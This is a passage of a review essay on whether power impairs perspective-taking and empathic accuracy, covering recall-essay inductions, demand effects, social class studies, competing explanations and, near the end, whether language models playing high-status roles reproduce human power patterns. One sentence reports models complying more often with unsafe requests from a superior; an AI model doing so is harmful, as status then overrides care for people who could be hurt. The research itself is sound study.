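|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall essay | 283 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| 2 | Word fragments | 288 | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.43 |
| 3 | More detailed recall essay | 258 | 4.77 | 4.37 | 4.21 |

In Study 1, students who recalled having power felt slightly less powerful than those who recalled lacking it (d = −0.18, with an interval from about −0.47 to 0.12), so the recall essay probably raised felt power very little, if at all.

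The students may have rushed. They did the study online and spent a median of 139 seconds reading the instructions, remembering an incident and describing it. The statements also resembled those psychologists use to measure how powerful people generally feel, so students may have reported how powerful they usually feel, whatever they had just written.

For Study 3, Imada and colleagues advertised a longer survey, asked for details such as where the incident happened and who was there, and added "currently" to each statement about power. This time the high-power writers felt more powerful than the low-power writers (d = 0.53, interval 0.23 to 0.83), much like the 0.55 that Guo and Yun found. So the essay can work, but we can't tell which change mattered, because Imada's team made them all at once and also switched from students to paid online participants. Even the improved low-power essay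 didn't make people feel significantly less powerful than the neutral one did.

Study 3 also tested Lammers and colleagues' idea that the essay works only when the memory comes easily. It found no evidence that ease of recall changed the essay's effect on felt power. But most people found remembering easy, so the study could compare them with only a few who found it hard.

The word fragments in Study 2 came from the experiment in which Schmid Mast and colleagues found that power improved people's judgments of others. Priming may work without people noticing, so a questionnaire about feelings might miss its effect, but the original experiment still lacks direct evidence that its participants differed in how powerful they felt.

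Another problem is that people dislike the essay task. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, tested it on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The essay was less effective at making workers feel powerful than another exercise they were more willing to do, and only the other exercise reproduced an earlier finding about power. Rinderknecht argues that this is because it is hard to feel powerful during a study you dislike.

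### Essays about power by people who didn't feel it

In the golf experiments by Cusack and colleagues, the essay meant to make people feel powerful seemed to work but may not have. The experiments repeated a study by Burgmer and Englich (2012), who had reported that recalling power made people much better at putting (d = 0.71, interval 0.03 to 1.38). Students spent three minutes writing about either a time they felt powerful over someone or an ordinary encounter from the day before. They then took eight putts from 1.5 metres and were promised a piece of candy for each one they made.

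Among 73 students, those who had written about power holed 4.25 putts on average and the others 4.05 (d = 0.12). Because these students putted better than those in the original study, Cusack's team doubled the distance for another 70. The averages were then 2.31 and 1.71 (d = 0.39, interval −0.1 to 0.86). In two online experiments, 149 and 312 people traced a shape while seeing only a mirror image of the line, and there was almost no difference between the groups. Combining all four experiments gave d = 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.22). Adding Burgmer and Englich's results raised this to 0.19, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

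In the 1.5-metre experiment, raters who didn't know which instructions each student had received saw a very large difference in power between the two sets of essays (d = 4.83). But when the students rated how much in charge they had felt during the incident, the difference was only 0.22 and not significant. For example, a student who wrote about babysitting a cousin who refused to go to bed might seem powerful to a rater, because they had authority over the child, but remember not feeling in charge.

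Cusack and colleagues consider whether this is a "red flag" for the method. In other experiments, though, including the one with longer putts, the writers reported feeling clearly more in charge. But the differences in performance didn't track the differences in reported power, so even if the essay slightly improves people's putting, power may not be the reason.

The question about being in charge was also about the remembered incident, not the present. Many researchers check whether the essay worked this way. In *Closing the gender gap in competitiveness through priming*, participants rated how much they had felt in power in the situation they described. High-power writers averaged 6.22 out of 9 and low-power writers 3.41, and the researchers concluded that the priming had worked well. But someone can remember being in complete control of a school play ten years ago without feeling powerful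 now.

### Guessing what the experimenter expects

Khademi's team did ask people how powerful they felt after the writing task, and found a far larger difference than Imada's. In a pretest with 292 people, those who wrote about having power averaged 5.16 out of 7, and those who wrote about having little power averaged 2.56 (d = 1.63). But people who have just been told to write about having power can easily guess which answer the researcher wants when asked how powerful they feel.

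A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is about and change their behaviour to fit. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who thinks power is supposed to make people callous can easily give herself a low score on a compassion questionnaire. She could also mislabel a few frightened faces on purpose, but she can't make herself better at recognising fear because the researcher hopes she will.

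To see how often people guess, Khademi and colleagues compared the essay with a method that gives people a little real power. One participant, the allocator, divided five lottery tickets among five others, the receivers, and couldn't keep any. Each ticket had a one in ten chance of winning a dollar. Another participant, the observer, watched but had no say. The instructions never mentioned power. The five tickets together were worth about 50 cents on average, yet in the pretest allocators rated their power at 5.38 out of 7, slightly higher than the high-power writers did.

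The main experiment had 1,633 participants, and the hypothesis was that power makes people take more risks. After the essay or the tickets, everyone did three risk-taking tasks. Before these tasks, half also reported how powerful they felt. Afterwards, everyone said what they thought the study was about, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list of 18 possible relationships and stating the direction of the effect.

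| Method | Asked about felt power first? | Guessed in own words | Guessed using the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | No | 0.5% | 7% |
| Lottery tickets | Yes | 5% | 32% |
| Recall essay | No | 10% | 33% |
| Recall essay | Yes | 12% | 46% |

Khademi and colleagues treat the answers to the open question as a lower limit on how many participants guessed the hypothesis, since some may not bother to write down a correct guess. They treat the answers to the list as an upper limit, since the list may prompt new guesses, which can't have affected participants' earlier choices.

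Khademi and colleagues have a weaker case that guessing distorts results. Power made people describe themselves as slightly more inclined to take risks, but it had no detectable effect on how they played a balloon-inflating computer game or chose between a sure sum and a gamble, both of which could earn them money. If guessing had produced the effect on self-descriptions, that effect should have been larger with the essay than with the tickets. The differences were in that direction but far from significant. They still advise against the essay, because a researcher can't know in advance which outcomes guessing will distort.

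In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence that participants are hard to steer. They acted as an ill-intentioned researcher might, pushing one group towards a result and the other away from it, in four classic comparisons of people's decisions. They found no evidence that this pressure eliminated or reversed any of the effects, either in a laboratory or on two online platforms. Demand alone is therefore unlikely to have produced a difference as large as the one in the original email experiment. The study is weaker evidence against demand effects in self-ratings of empathy, where participants lose nothing by changing an answer.

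Excluding people who guess the hypothesis can also make the groups unequal. In Cusack's first mirror-tracing experiment, the researchers planned these exclusions in advance. After other exclusions, 76 people who had written about power and 84 controls remained. The researchers then removed 10 people from the power group and one from the control group for guessing the hypothesis. Perceptive people may be more likely to guess what a study is about, so in a study of how well people read others, removing guessers mainly from the high-power group could make power appear to reduce perceptiveness.

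### Which group changed?

Researchers who compare only high power with low power often attribute the whole difference to high power, as Schaerer and colleagues found. This can be misleading, because recalling powerlessness also changes how powerful people feel. In Khademi's pretest, neutral writers rated their felt power at 3.94 on average, so slightly more than half of the gap between high-power and low-power writers came from recalling powerlessness. In Imada's Study 3, about 70% of the gap came from recalling power. Because the split varies, researchers can't correct a two-group study by assuming that a neutral group would have fallen in the middle.

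The choice of neutral group also matters. Khademi's neutral writers described a trip to the grocery store. The researchers also intended the observers in the ticket game to be neutral, but the observers rated their power at 2.71, much lower than the neutral writers did and about the same as the receivers, who depended on the allocator. People seem to feel powerless when they watch someone else make a decision they have no say in.

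Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) distinguished social power, meaning influence over others, from personal power, meaning freedom from others' influence, and reported that they affect stereotyping in opposite ways. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated the experiment with 295 people instead of 113. People who recalled social power stereotyped less than those who recalled personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Without the control group, a reader might have concluded that influence over others makes people stereotype less.

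In their reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers argued that the results largely support their own findings. They attributed the weaker effects to an unreliable measure of stereotyping and said the data are still consistent with medium-sized effects.

### What a null result means

If an experiment finds no effect of power, either power has no effect on the outcome or the participants never felt powerful. Researchers can't tell which without a check that the induction worked. Imada's first two studies therefore provide almost no evidence about how feeling powerful affects concern for reputation. Study 3 provides some, because the high-power essay worked. Participants who wrote it cared about their reputation as much as those who wrote a neutral essay, and the interval rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the low-power essay failed, the study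 can't test the prediction about powerless people.

Suppose the essay works in half of studies, and that when it works, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If power has no effect, 95% of studies will find nothing significant. If power does have an effect, about 58% will still find nothing, mostly because the essay failed. A null result without a check is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if power has no effect as if it has one. When a check has shown that the essay worked, a null result is nearly five times as likely if power has no effect (95% versus 20%).

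An essay may make people feel more powerful but still have too weak an effect on emotion reading for a small study to detect. Suppose it raises felt power by 0.53 standard deviations, as in Imada's Study 3, and each standard deviation of felt power lowers emotion-reading accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups would differ in accuracy by only about 0.16 standard deviations, and a study would need roughly 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

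Positive results need the same scrutiny. If writing an essay didn't change people's sense of power, any difference in their behaviour must have come from something else, such as chance, mood or a vivid memory.

Asking people how powerful they feel just before the main task makes them more likely to guess the hypothesis, so Khademi and colleagues recommend asking a separate but similar sample. Alternatively, researchers can give people real control over something others want, as in the ticket game, and then test how well they understand the people who depend on them.

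### Social class and reading faces

Studies of people with real advantages don't depend on the essay, and most of the best-known ones concern social class. Kraus, Côté and Keltner (2010) reported that people of lower social class did better on several tests of empathic accuracy. In one comparison, people without a college education read emotions from photographs of faces better than college-educated people did. But Deveney and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the link in three large online samples. They suggested that the original result might apply only to people like those Kraus had studied, who were students and employees at a large public university.

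Psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, and New York University then tried to settle the disagreement. They used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (the Eyes Test), in which people see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words fits each one. Participants also said whether they were poor, working class, middle class, upper-middle class or upper class.

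Among 300 Americans, people of higher social class tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.17 (interval −0.28 to −0.06). A preregistered repeat with about 450 people found a correlation of −0.25 (interval −0.34 to −0.16). On average, scores fell by about 1.2 points for each step up in class, so an upper-middle-class person would score a little over two points below a working-class one. Adjusting for age, gender and race hardly changed this.

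A direct replication reproduced these results, which is rare in this field, but the difference is small. Class accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores in one sample and 6% in the other. The researchers attribute Deveney's null results to problematic samples, mostly from a cognitive-testing website. That might be right, but the meta-analysis that Hall and colleagues describe found the opposite pattern, with people of higher class judging others in recordings more accurately. The link between class and reading emotions may therefore depend on the test or the sample.

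### Social class and the Director Task

The same researchers also tested visual perspective-taking with the Director Task. Participants look at a set of shelves from the front, while a cartoon figure, the director, stands behind the shelves and asks for objects to be moved. Some compartments have a back panel, so the director can't see what they contain. If the director asks for a cup and can see only one of the two cups on the shelves, the participant should choose that one. Almost any adult can work this out, so people who make mistakes mostly have the ability but aren't using it.

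For comparison, participants also did trials with no director, in which they only had to ignore objects on a dark background. A competing object, such as the second cup, should add more mistakes in the director trials, because only those trials require participants to consider someone else's view. The researchers predicted that this difference would be larger among people of higher class.

They tested 59 students at New York University and then another 70 in a preregistered repeat. The predicted pattern was statistically significant in both samples. Together, the samples suggest that each step up in class multiplied the director's extra effect on the odds of a mistake by about 2.8, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.7.

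But the class difference appeared on different kinds of trial in the two samples. In the first, the published coefficients imply that each step up in class tripled the odds of a mistake on trials that required taking the director's view, and made little difference on the others. In the repeat, each step raised those odds by only about half. The largest class difference was on the easiest trials, with no director and no competing object, where each step multiplied the odds of a mistake by about eight. The estimates for particular kinds of trial are imprecise in samples this small, but a difference on the easiest trials looks more like carelessness or confusion about the rule than a failure to consider someone else's view. So the repeat is weaker evidence than its significant result suggests.

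The task may also be unreliable for adults, as Newey, Koldewyn and Ramsey warn in *The influence of prosocial priming on visual perspective taking and automatic imitation* (2019). They gave a version of it to 153 people in Wales, who did so well that the test couldn't distinguish between groups. The New York students had made mistakes on about 43% of the trials that required taking the director's view, although both teams drew their materials from the same earlier study. Newey and colleagues found that scores varied widely across other studies too.

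### From class to rank

Even a reliable class difference would be poor evidence about power, since a wealthy person may control nothing that others want. The researchers in California and New York attribute their results to culture. They say people who grow up with little money learn to pay attention to others because they often need their help, while wealthier people can manage more on their own. This explanation is partly about dependence, which is part of the definition of power. But it concerns habits learned over a lifetime, so we can't infer from it whether someone would become less observant after a promotion.

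Studies of people who manage others would be more useful, but they are scarce. Guinote and Phillips (2010) compared managers and subordinates in the hotel industry and reported that power can increase stereotyping. Hotel managers control other people's work, so this study is closer to the popular claim than any that uses an essay. But stereotyping isn't the same as misreading people, since a manager may assume that young receptionists are unreliable and still see at once that one of them is upset. In Côté's study of employees, concern for others was more closely tied to accuracy among those with more power, which doesn't suggest that rank makes everyone worse at reading people.

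None of these comparisons can show which came first, since people who pay less attention to others may be more likely to gain money or rank.

Real managers also answer to someone. A regional manager may watch the chief executive's face closely in meetings and never notice that the office cleaner has been crying. Laboratory studies seldom examine how the other person's power affects the participant, because they usually vary only how powerful the participant feels. Imada and colleagues note that just 3.8% of the studies in the review by Feenstra and colleagues varied the power of the person the participant was dealing with.

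## If power has an effect, is it inability, inattention or poor information?

It is uncertain whether power makes people worse at understanding others, but psychologists have proposed several reasons why it might, and these call for different remedies. Suppose a ward manager doesn't notice that one of her nurses is about to resign. She may have lost some of her skill at reading people, she may be preoccupied with the budget, or the nurse may be hiding his unhappiness because he needs a reference from her. Training might restore a lost skill, but it wouldn't help a manager who is too busy to look or whose staff hide their feelings from her.

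### Six explanations and their predictions

The social psychologist Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that powerful people tend to stereotype those below them instead of getting to know them as individuals. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, summarize her three reasons. Employees depend on the boss for pay and assignments, so they have reason to study the boss, who doesn't depend on them in the same way. The boss also has many employees to keep track of, while each employee usually has one boss. And people with dominant personalities may both seek power and be quick to stereotype. This last reason is about who gains power rather than what power does, so it can't explain a difference between people randomly assigned to roles in an experiment.

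Magee and Smith (2013) proposed that the less dependent person in a relationship feels more distant from the other. Overbeck and Park think that powerful people pay close attention to others when their work requires it. Galinsky's group proposed that powerful people start from their own viewpoint and adjust too little for other people's. Several of these accounts draw on the approach-inhibition theory, according to which power turns people's attention towards rewards and powerlessness turns it towards threats. The remaining explanation is that subordinates limit what their superiors see.

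All six could explain why the manager misses the resignation, but each also makes a prediction of its own.

| Explanation | Why she misses it | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | Nothing she wants depends on the nurse | If his opinion decided her bonus, she would study him closely |
| Overload | She has 25 nurses to watch | Anyone watching 25 people would miss as much, with or without power |
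| Social distance | She feels remote from him | She would notice if she felt close to him, with the same control and workload |
| Goal relevance | Her task this week is the budget | On tasks that require knowing the staff, she would do better than people without power |
| Insufficient adjustment | She is content and assumes that he is too | Her mistakes would lean towards her own feelings, and she would be right about contented nurses |
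| Unclear signals | He hides his feelings from her | A stranger watching a recording of their conversation would miss it too |

Dependence and distance are the hardest to separate, because Magee and Smith think unequal dependence creates the distance. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make the manager feel closer to the nurse without giving him more control over her.

### Bosses who remembered more than their subordinates

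Overbeck and Park tested Fiske's theory by having 82 students exchange emails with four people who were really computer scripts. They randomly assigned each participant to play either a professor, who decided on requests, or a student, who made them. Each message contained one detail relevant to the request, such as having left an assignment to the last minute, and one irrelevant detail, such as having once played on the amateur golf circuit. Each sender also had a personality: irresponsible, rigid, competent or unintelligent.

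The professors learned more about the students than the students did about the professors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people study those who control their outcomes. The difference was very large (d = 1.6 for recalling relevant details). Professors were also better at matching details to senders and at telling the four personalities apart.

Overbeck and Park worried that their volunteers, who were students in real life, had simply found the professor's role more interesting. Those playing professors may also have tried to behave as good professors should, since Schmid Mast and her co-workers found that people expect leaders to be more attuned to others than subordinates are. And professors had to use the messages to make decisions, while students could skim the replies. The second study therefore had participants play judges and attorneys, roles none of them had held,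 and required attorneys to summarize each reply and plan their next step. The judges still did better. But participants probably also believe that good judges listen carefully, so those playing judges may still have been trying to live up to the role.

In the third study, the judges also received memos on running the court, such as one about how to cover a retiring colleague's cases. The judges had to decide what to do, while attorneys read the same memos and summarized the decisions.

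| Study | Relevant details recalled, high power / low power | Relevant details matched to the right sender, high power / low power |
|---|---|---|
| 1: professors and students | 5.8 / 1.6 of 12 | 8.5 / 4.7 of 12 |
| 2: judges and attorneys | 5.3 / 2.6 of 12 | 8.3 / 6.3 of 12 |
| 3: judges and attorneys, with memos | 4.7 / 3.6 of 6 | 5.1 / 5.1 of 6 |

Judges still recalled more of what people had written, but they were no longer better at remembering who had written it. They also reported giving 53% of their concern to the emails, compared with 64% for attorneys. Overbeck and Park conclude that responsibility for an organisation draws powerful people's attention away from individuals. They also report a further study in which the only extra burden was rehearsing a string of digits, and the powerful kept their advantage. They think extra work distracts powerful people only if it matters to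 their role.

The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they first appear to. Judges improved after the memos arrived, matching 70% of the relevant details to the right sender in the second study and 86% in the third. The gap closed because attorneys improved even more, from 52% to 85%. The third study made matching easier by using three senders instead of four and half as many emails, and two groups that both score around 85% have little room to differ. Showing that the memos did harm would have required comparing judges with and without memos on the same emails.

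There are also two ways to defend Fiske's theory against these experiments. Students in the role play lost nothing real if a professor refused to meet them, so they may not have felt dependent enough to pay attention. And everyone dealt with the same number of people, so the studies lacked the imbalance that is supposed to overload a real boss. One kind of mental load, the digit task, didn't erase the advantage, but participants dealt with only four correspondents, far fewer than a boss with 25 nurses.

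Fiske's side has its own experiments. Overbeck and Park describe one in which Goodwin, Gubin, Fiske and Yzerbyt (2000) gave some participants 30% of the say in hiring interns and others none. Those with a say spent relatively more time reading information that fitted an ethnic stereotype. This tests fairly directly whether control over others changes attention, but reading time is an ambiguous measure. In Overbeck and Park's third study, judges spent about 230 seconds on each email and attorneys about 560, but the judges remembered more.

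Among the explanations based on attention, goal relevance therefore has the best direct support. It also explains why the professors' advantage in recall in the first study was large for facts relevant to a request but not significant for other facts. *Power and the objectification of social targets* reports a similar pattern in six studies, in which power made people's readiness to approach someone depend more on how useful that person was to their goals. For example, a manager might know which nurses can cover Sunday but not know that one of them has a dying mother.

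Some evidence on attention in general points the same way. In *A Powerful Vision*, Guinote, Reese and Wilkinson primed people with power or powerlessness, then had them search displays for a target. The priming affected attention guided by what people were looking for, but not attention drawn by whatever stood out. However, the task didn't involve understanding other people, and priming doesn't reliably make people feel powerful.

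### Does attention return when the goal changes?

If a new instruction makes powerful people accurate again, they can't have lost the ability. Schmid Mast's comparison of leadership styles comes closest to testing this, and it found that empathic leaders judged others more accurately than egoistic ones.

Other experiments changed what powerful people attended to but didn't measure accuracy. In *A matter of focus* (2017), Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues asked 76 students to write about a good event that had happened either to themselves or to someone they knew. The students then played the organizer of a big sports event and decided on measures that would affect the athletes, such as mandatory drug tests. Those who had written about someone else felt more responsible for others, averaging 6.99 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.36 for those who had written about themselves, a difference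 of 0.63 points (interval 0.08 to 1.18).

In a second experiment, 85 students played either a manager or an assistant. After writing about another person, managers felt much more responsible than assistants (6.57 compared with 5.13). After writing about themselves, managers and assistants didn't differ significantly (5.95 and 5.46). Attention to others therefore seemed to matter mainly for people about to receive power, although the difference between managers who wrote about another person and those who wrote about themselves just missed significance (p = 0.058).

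A people-centred goal appears to have a similar effect. Overbeck and Park (2006), in *Powerful perceivers, powerless objects*, told some people in powerful roles to look after others' wellbeing and some to boost overall performance. According to Scholl and colleagues, those told to look after others' wellbeing treated others more considerately.

People who feel responsible, or act considerately, may still misjudge what others want. A manager who wants to take better care of her staff, for example, may organize a party for a nurse who would rather have the evening off. None of these experiments paid participants for accurate judgments, which would be the most direct way to find out how well they could judge others if they tried.

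Holding leaders accountable is another popular remedy. Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch* (2009), an article from the business school where Galinsky then taught, recommends making leaders feel responsible for their subordinates and answerable for how they lead. This makes sense if the problem is inattention, but the 2006 experiments described in the article didn't test accountability.

This evidence favours inattention over inability, but it can't rule out a slow loss of skill. The participants held power for a single session at most, and someone who has run a company for 20 years may be out of practice at reading people. Researchers could test long-serving managers and similar people without authority twice, once without payment and once with a payment for each correct answer. If the managers did worse than the others only when unpaid, they would still have the ability. If they did worse both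 times, they might have lost the ability or never had it.

### One's own viewpoint and distance from others

The insufficient-adjustment account predicts errors in a particular direction, and the sarcastic-email study tested for them. That study was the account's main direct support, but Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce its result. The letter-E study can't take its place because its result also failed to replicate.

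The account still has some support from studies of emotion. Schmid Mast and colleagues conclude in their review that powerful people tend to project their own traits and feelings onto others, except when their hold on power is in danger. If so, they are evidently able to adjust when a mistake could lose them their position, but otherwise often don't bother. Kellogg Insight similarly suggests that powerful people may consider other viewpoints less to save attention for more important tasks. On that reading, insufficient adjustment describes the mistakes that inattentive people make rather than a separate cause of them.

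Researchers have done less to test social distance as an explanation of misreading. Bombari and colleagues cite an experiment by Lammers and others in which people primed with power were less willing to collaborate with a partner on a series of games. That fits the theory, but someone who prefers to work alone may still understand a partner well. In the study of strangers describing painful events, talkers felt less connected to listeners with a high sense of power, but the researchers hadn't assigned that power. Neither study shows that feeling distant makes people less accurate. In Scholl's second experiment, writing about someone else changed managers' sense of responsibility without making them feel closer to their assistants, so attention to others can apparently change while distance stays the same.

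### Two routes to another person's mind

Bombari and colleagues suggest that understanding others has at least two parts, which power may affect differently, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a single skill. The first part, mentalizing, is their term for deliberate inference about another person's goals and beliefs. For example, someone who knows that a colleague applied for a job might work out that he must be disappointed. The second part, mirroring, is internally simulating another person's state, supposedly with little effort, as when someone winces on seeing a colleague wince.

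They classify the letter E and the sarcastic email as tests of mentalizing. They argue that reading faces in photographs depends more on mirroring, because people automatically copy expressions they see, and because some studies have found that autistic children, who typically have difficulty with mentalizing, recognize expressions as well as other children do. Judging people in a conversation or a video requires both mentalizing and mirroring. Power might therefore harm performance on one kind of test and improve it on another.

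However, the theory doesn't yet predict whether power raises or lowers either skill, so almost any result would fit it. If powerful people feel distant from others, they may mentalize more, because people use a brain region associated with mentalizing when they judge someone unlike themselves. But if powerful people are absorbed in themselves, they may mentalize less, and one study found more activity in regions associated with mentalizing among people of lower status. For mirroring, Bombari and colleagues cite evidence that powerful people display their subordinates' feelings more than subordinates display theirs, which conflicts with Obhi's claim that powerful people mirror others less.

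The theory also has trouble explaining why Galinsky's group and Schmid Mast's group got opposite results, even though both used the recall essay and photographs of faces. Bombari and colleagues suggest that participants may have remembered their experiences in different ways. Thinking about the circumstances of an event may get someone into the habit of inference, while reliving how it felt may make them readier to mirror. They offer this as speculation, though it would be easy to test by telling participants which way to remember. Both results they list for mentalizing tasks come from the 2006 paper, and neither replicated, so little evidence remains that power harms this skill in particular.

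### Are subordinates harder to read?

In live conversation, a boss may misread an employee because the employee reveals little. The psychologist Snodgrass began studying such conversations in *Women's Intuition* (1985), which examined whether women's reputation for sensitivity comes from being in subordinate roles. She randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the boss and the other the subordinate. After working together, each person rated themselves, their partner, and how they thought their partner saw them. Comparing one person's guesses with the other's answers shows how accurate the guesses were.

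In that study and a second one in 1992, subordinates were better at judging what the boss thought of them, while bosses were better at judging how subordinates saw themselves. Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008) found the same pattern in 20 pairs who acted out a job interview. When people guessed what their partner thought of them, their guesses correlated with the partner's actual opinion at 0.55 for subordinates and 0.19 for bosses. When they guessed how their partner saw himself or herself, the correlations were 0.13 for subordinates and 0.49 for bosses.

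Both of the high correlations are about the subordinate, and common knowledge about that role may have produced them. Everyone knows that a subordinate in a job interview doesn't lead or control the conversation, so a boss can predict much of what any subordinate will answer without having noticed anything about this one. A later reanalysis of the 20 pairs removed this shared knowledge by subtracting the average rating for each question, which left only accuracy about the particular partner. Subordinates then did better than bosses on both kinds of judgment, with an average correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.13 for bosses. The difference only just reached significance, and with so few pairs it could easily be much smaller or larger.

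That result agrees with Fiske's view that dependent people study those they depend on, but it would also appear if bosses were easier to read. In *Interpersonal Sensitivity: Expressivity or Perceptivity?* (1998), Snodgrass, Hecht and Ploutz-Snyder found evidence that the difference came from the person sending the signals rather than the one reading them. Bombari and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that people with more power are more expressive in live conversation. They also list an experiment by Judith Hall and others in which people in a high-power role read their partners' nonverbal messages less accurately, and they attribute this to the ambiguity of the subordinates' messages.

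Employees have good reasons to be ambiguous. A nurse who thinks the new rota is foolish may tell his manager that it will take some getting used to, while the manager can say outright that his paperwork is late. After an hour together, he knows what she thinks of him without having revealed what he thinks of her.

Hall, Carter and Horgan suggest another way subordinates might gain an advantage without trying harder. People notice behaviour that doesn't fit a role, so a boss's nervous laugh may catch an employee's attention when the same laugh from a junior colleague would not. If so, subordinates should be better than others at reading superiors only when the superiors behave in ways that don't fit their role.

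In experiments with photographs or recorded voices, everyone judges the same material, so unclear signals can't explain any effect of power. These experiments also can't show whether people are harder to read around someone with power, because the actors are trying to be understood. To find out how much this matters at work, researchers could record employees talking to their manager and to each other, then ask strangers what the employees were feeling. If the strangers did much worse with the conversations that included the manager, her staff would be hiding their feelings from her, regardless of how well she could read them.

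## Do AI models understand people less when they are given power?

Researchers can come close to testing the same language model with and without power. They can start many copies of it, tell some that they are managers and others that they are assistants, and ask every copy the same questions. This isn't possible with a person, who can't be given power, tested, and then tested again as if she had never had it. Deciding what to measure is harder than setting up this comparison.

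| Measure in people | Closest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Perspective-taking and empathic accuracy | Scores on questions about what others know or feel |
| Unprompted perspective-taking | Taking account of a user's knowledge or feelings when nobody asks about them |
| Empathic concern | Treatment of those over whom the model has control |
| Mimicry | Echoing another speaker's wording |
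| Motor resonance | Similar internal activity when the model processes text about itself and about someone else |

In AI models, the counterpart to empathic concern covers only behaviour, since a model can treat others well or badly whether or not it feels anything. The counterpart to motor resonance is an even looser match because it doesn't involve movement.

### How well do models judge what people know and feel?

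AI researchers usually call this ability theory of mind, which means much the same as mentalizing. The classic test is the false-belief task. A woman puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, her son moves it to a cupboard, and the person or model taking the test has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know the chocolate was moved.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview of the field, reports that leading models now match people on many tests of this kind. It adds that small changes to the format can still cause errors, and that a model may correctly state what someone believes but then not act on it. *SimpleToM* (2024) examined a similar gap between working out what a character knows and using that to predict or judge her actions. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed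 carton is sour, but then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. Adults make similar mistakes in the Director Task, where they can work out what the director sees but don't always use it.

Researchers disagree about whether high scores show a general ability. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most who have examined language models are sceptical. Much of their case rests on altered versions of familiar tests. In one, a bag is transparent, so a character can see its contents whatever the label says, but models have answered as if she couldn't. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than of beliefs. A model that fails to infer that people can see through a transparent bag will misjudge what the character knows, even if it reasons well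 about her beliefs.

Many of the reported failures also come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models' performance on these tests more robust. The failures are therefore a poor guide to how often today's best models would make the same mistakes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave two small models false-belief stories. The researchers could tell from the models' internal activity both what the main character believed and what was true. When they altered that activity, the models' answers changed, so the models were using this information and not merely storing it.

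That doesn't mean that models have mechanisms used only for understanding minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, solves false-belief tasks. One group of components detects that a representation of the world differs from the world's current state, and another retrieves the answer. The same arrangement appeared when the model answered questions about outdated photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs, and even in tasks without ordinary language.

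A model can use a general mechanism and still answer questions about people correctly. But if Sahin and colleagues are right, a role that made the model worse at questions about false beliefs by disturbing this mechanism should also make it worse at questions about outdated photographs. A drop on both would mean that the model had become less accurate in general, rather than worse at understanding people in particular.

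Recent evidence on emotions is more limited. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave small and large models standard psychological tests and found that they did well at cognitive empathy (understanding thoughts and emotions) but scored far below people on affective empathy (sharing emotions). The second result is hard to interpret because it comes from a questionnaire about one's own feelings. A model that has learned to deny having feelings will get a low score, however well it would treat someone in distress.

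### Would models pick up a human pattern from text?

Language models' training text includes managers' emails, court transcripts and novels about kings. If powerful people pay less attention to their readers, a model that predicts their emails well has to reproduce some of that inattention. Models also learn from what people say about power, and the internet contains plenty of articles claiming that power destroys empathy and far more stories about heartless bosses. So a model playing a boss might become less perceptive even if real bosses don't, because that is how people write about them.

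Differences in power show up in ordinary wording. *Echoes of power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and Pang, 2011) found that in group discussions, people with less power immediately echo others' linguistic style more than people with more power do. Style here means the use of small words such as articles and prepositions, which few writers choose deliberately. The pattern held both for differences in status and for situations in which one person depended on another, which is closer to how psychologists define power.

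Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether models do the same. They had six models, including GPT-5, play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. To learn how each role normally talks, they simulated conversations between two people in the same role, such as two principals or two teachers. For eight types of small word, they counted how often a speaker's usage was closer to the other role's norm than to their own.

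The low-status speaker adapted slightly more in all six models, but by at most 0.7 of the eight types, and none of the differences was significant. If the models were independent and equally likely to lean either way, all six would lean in the predicted direction about one time in 64. But they aren't independent, because they were trained on much the same text.

Pronouns showed a clearer pattern. Leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other people, and four of the six models reproduced this. When GPT-4.1 played the low-status role, "I" and similar words made up 2.32% of what it wrote, compared with 1.66% in the high-status role. Models also complied more with superiors. GPT-5, for example, complied with 7.4% of unsafe requests from a superior and 5.2% of those from a subordinate. So models pick up some human habits connected with power, but none of these measures tests whether a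 model playing the boss understands the other party less well.

Echoing is also a doubtful sign that a model is paying attention. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared sixteen models with people and found that every model repeated more of the previous speaker's words and meaning than people do. This may reflect how developers train models to answer, or just how models predict text. A customer-service model that repeats a caller's phrases may still have misunderstood the complaint.

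### How do models treat others when they are in charge?

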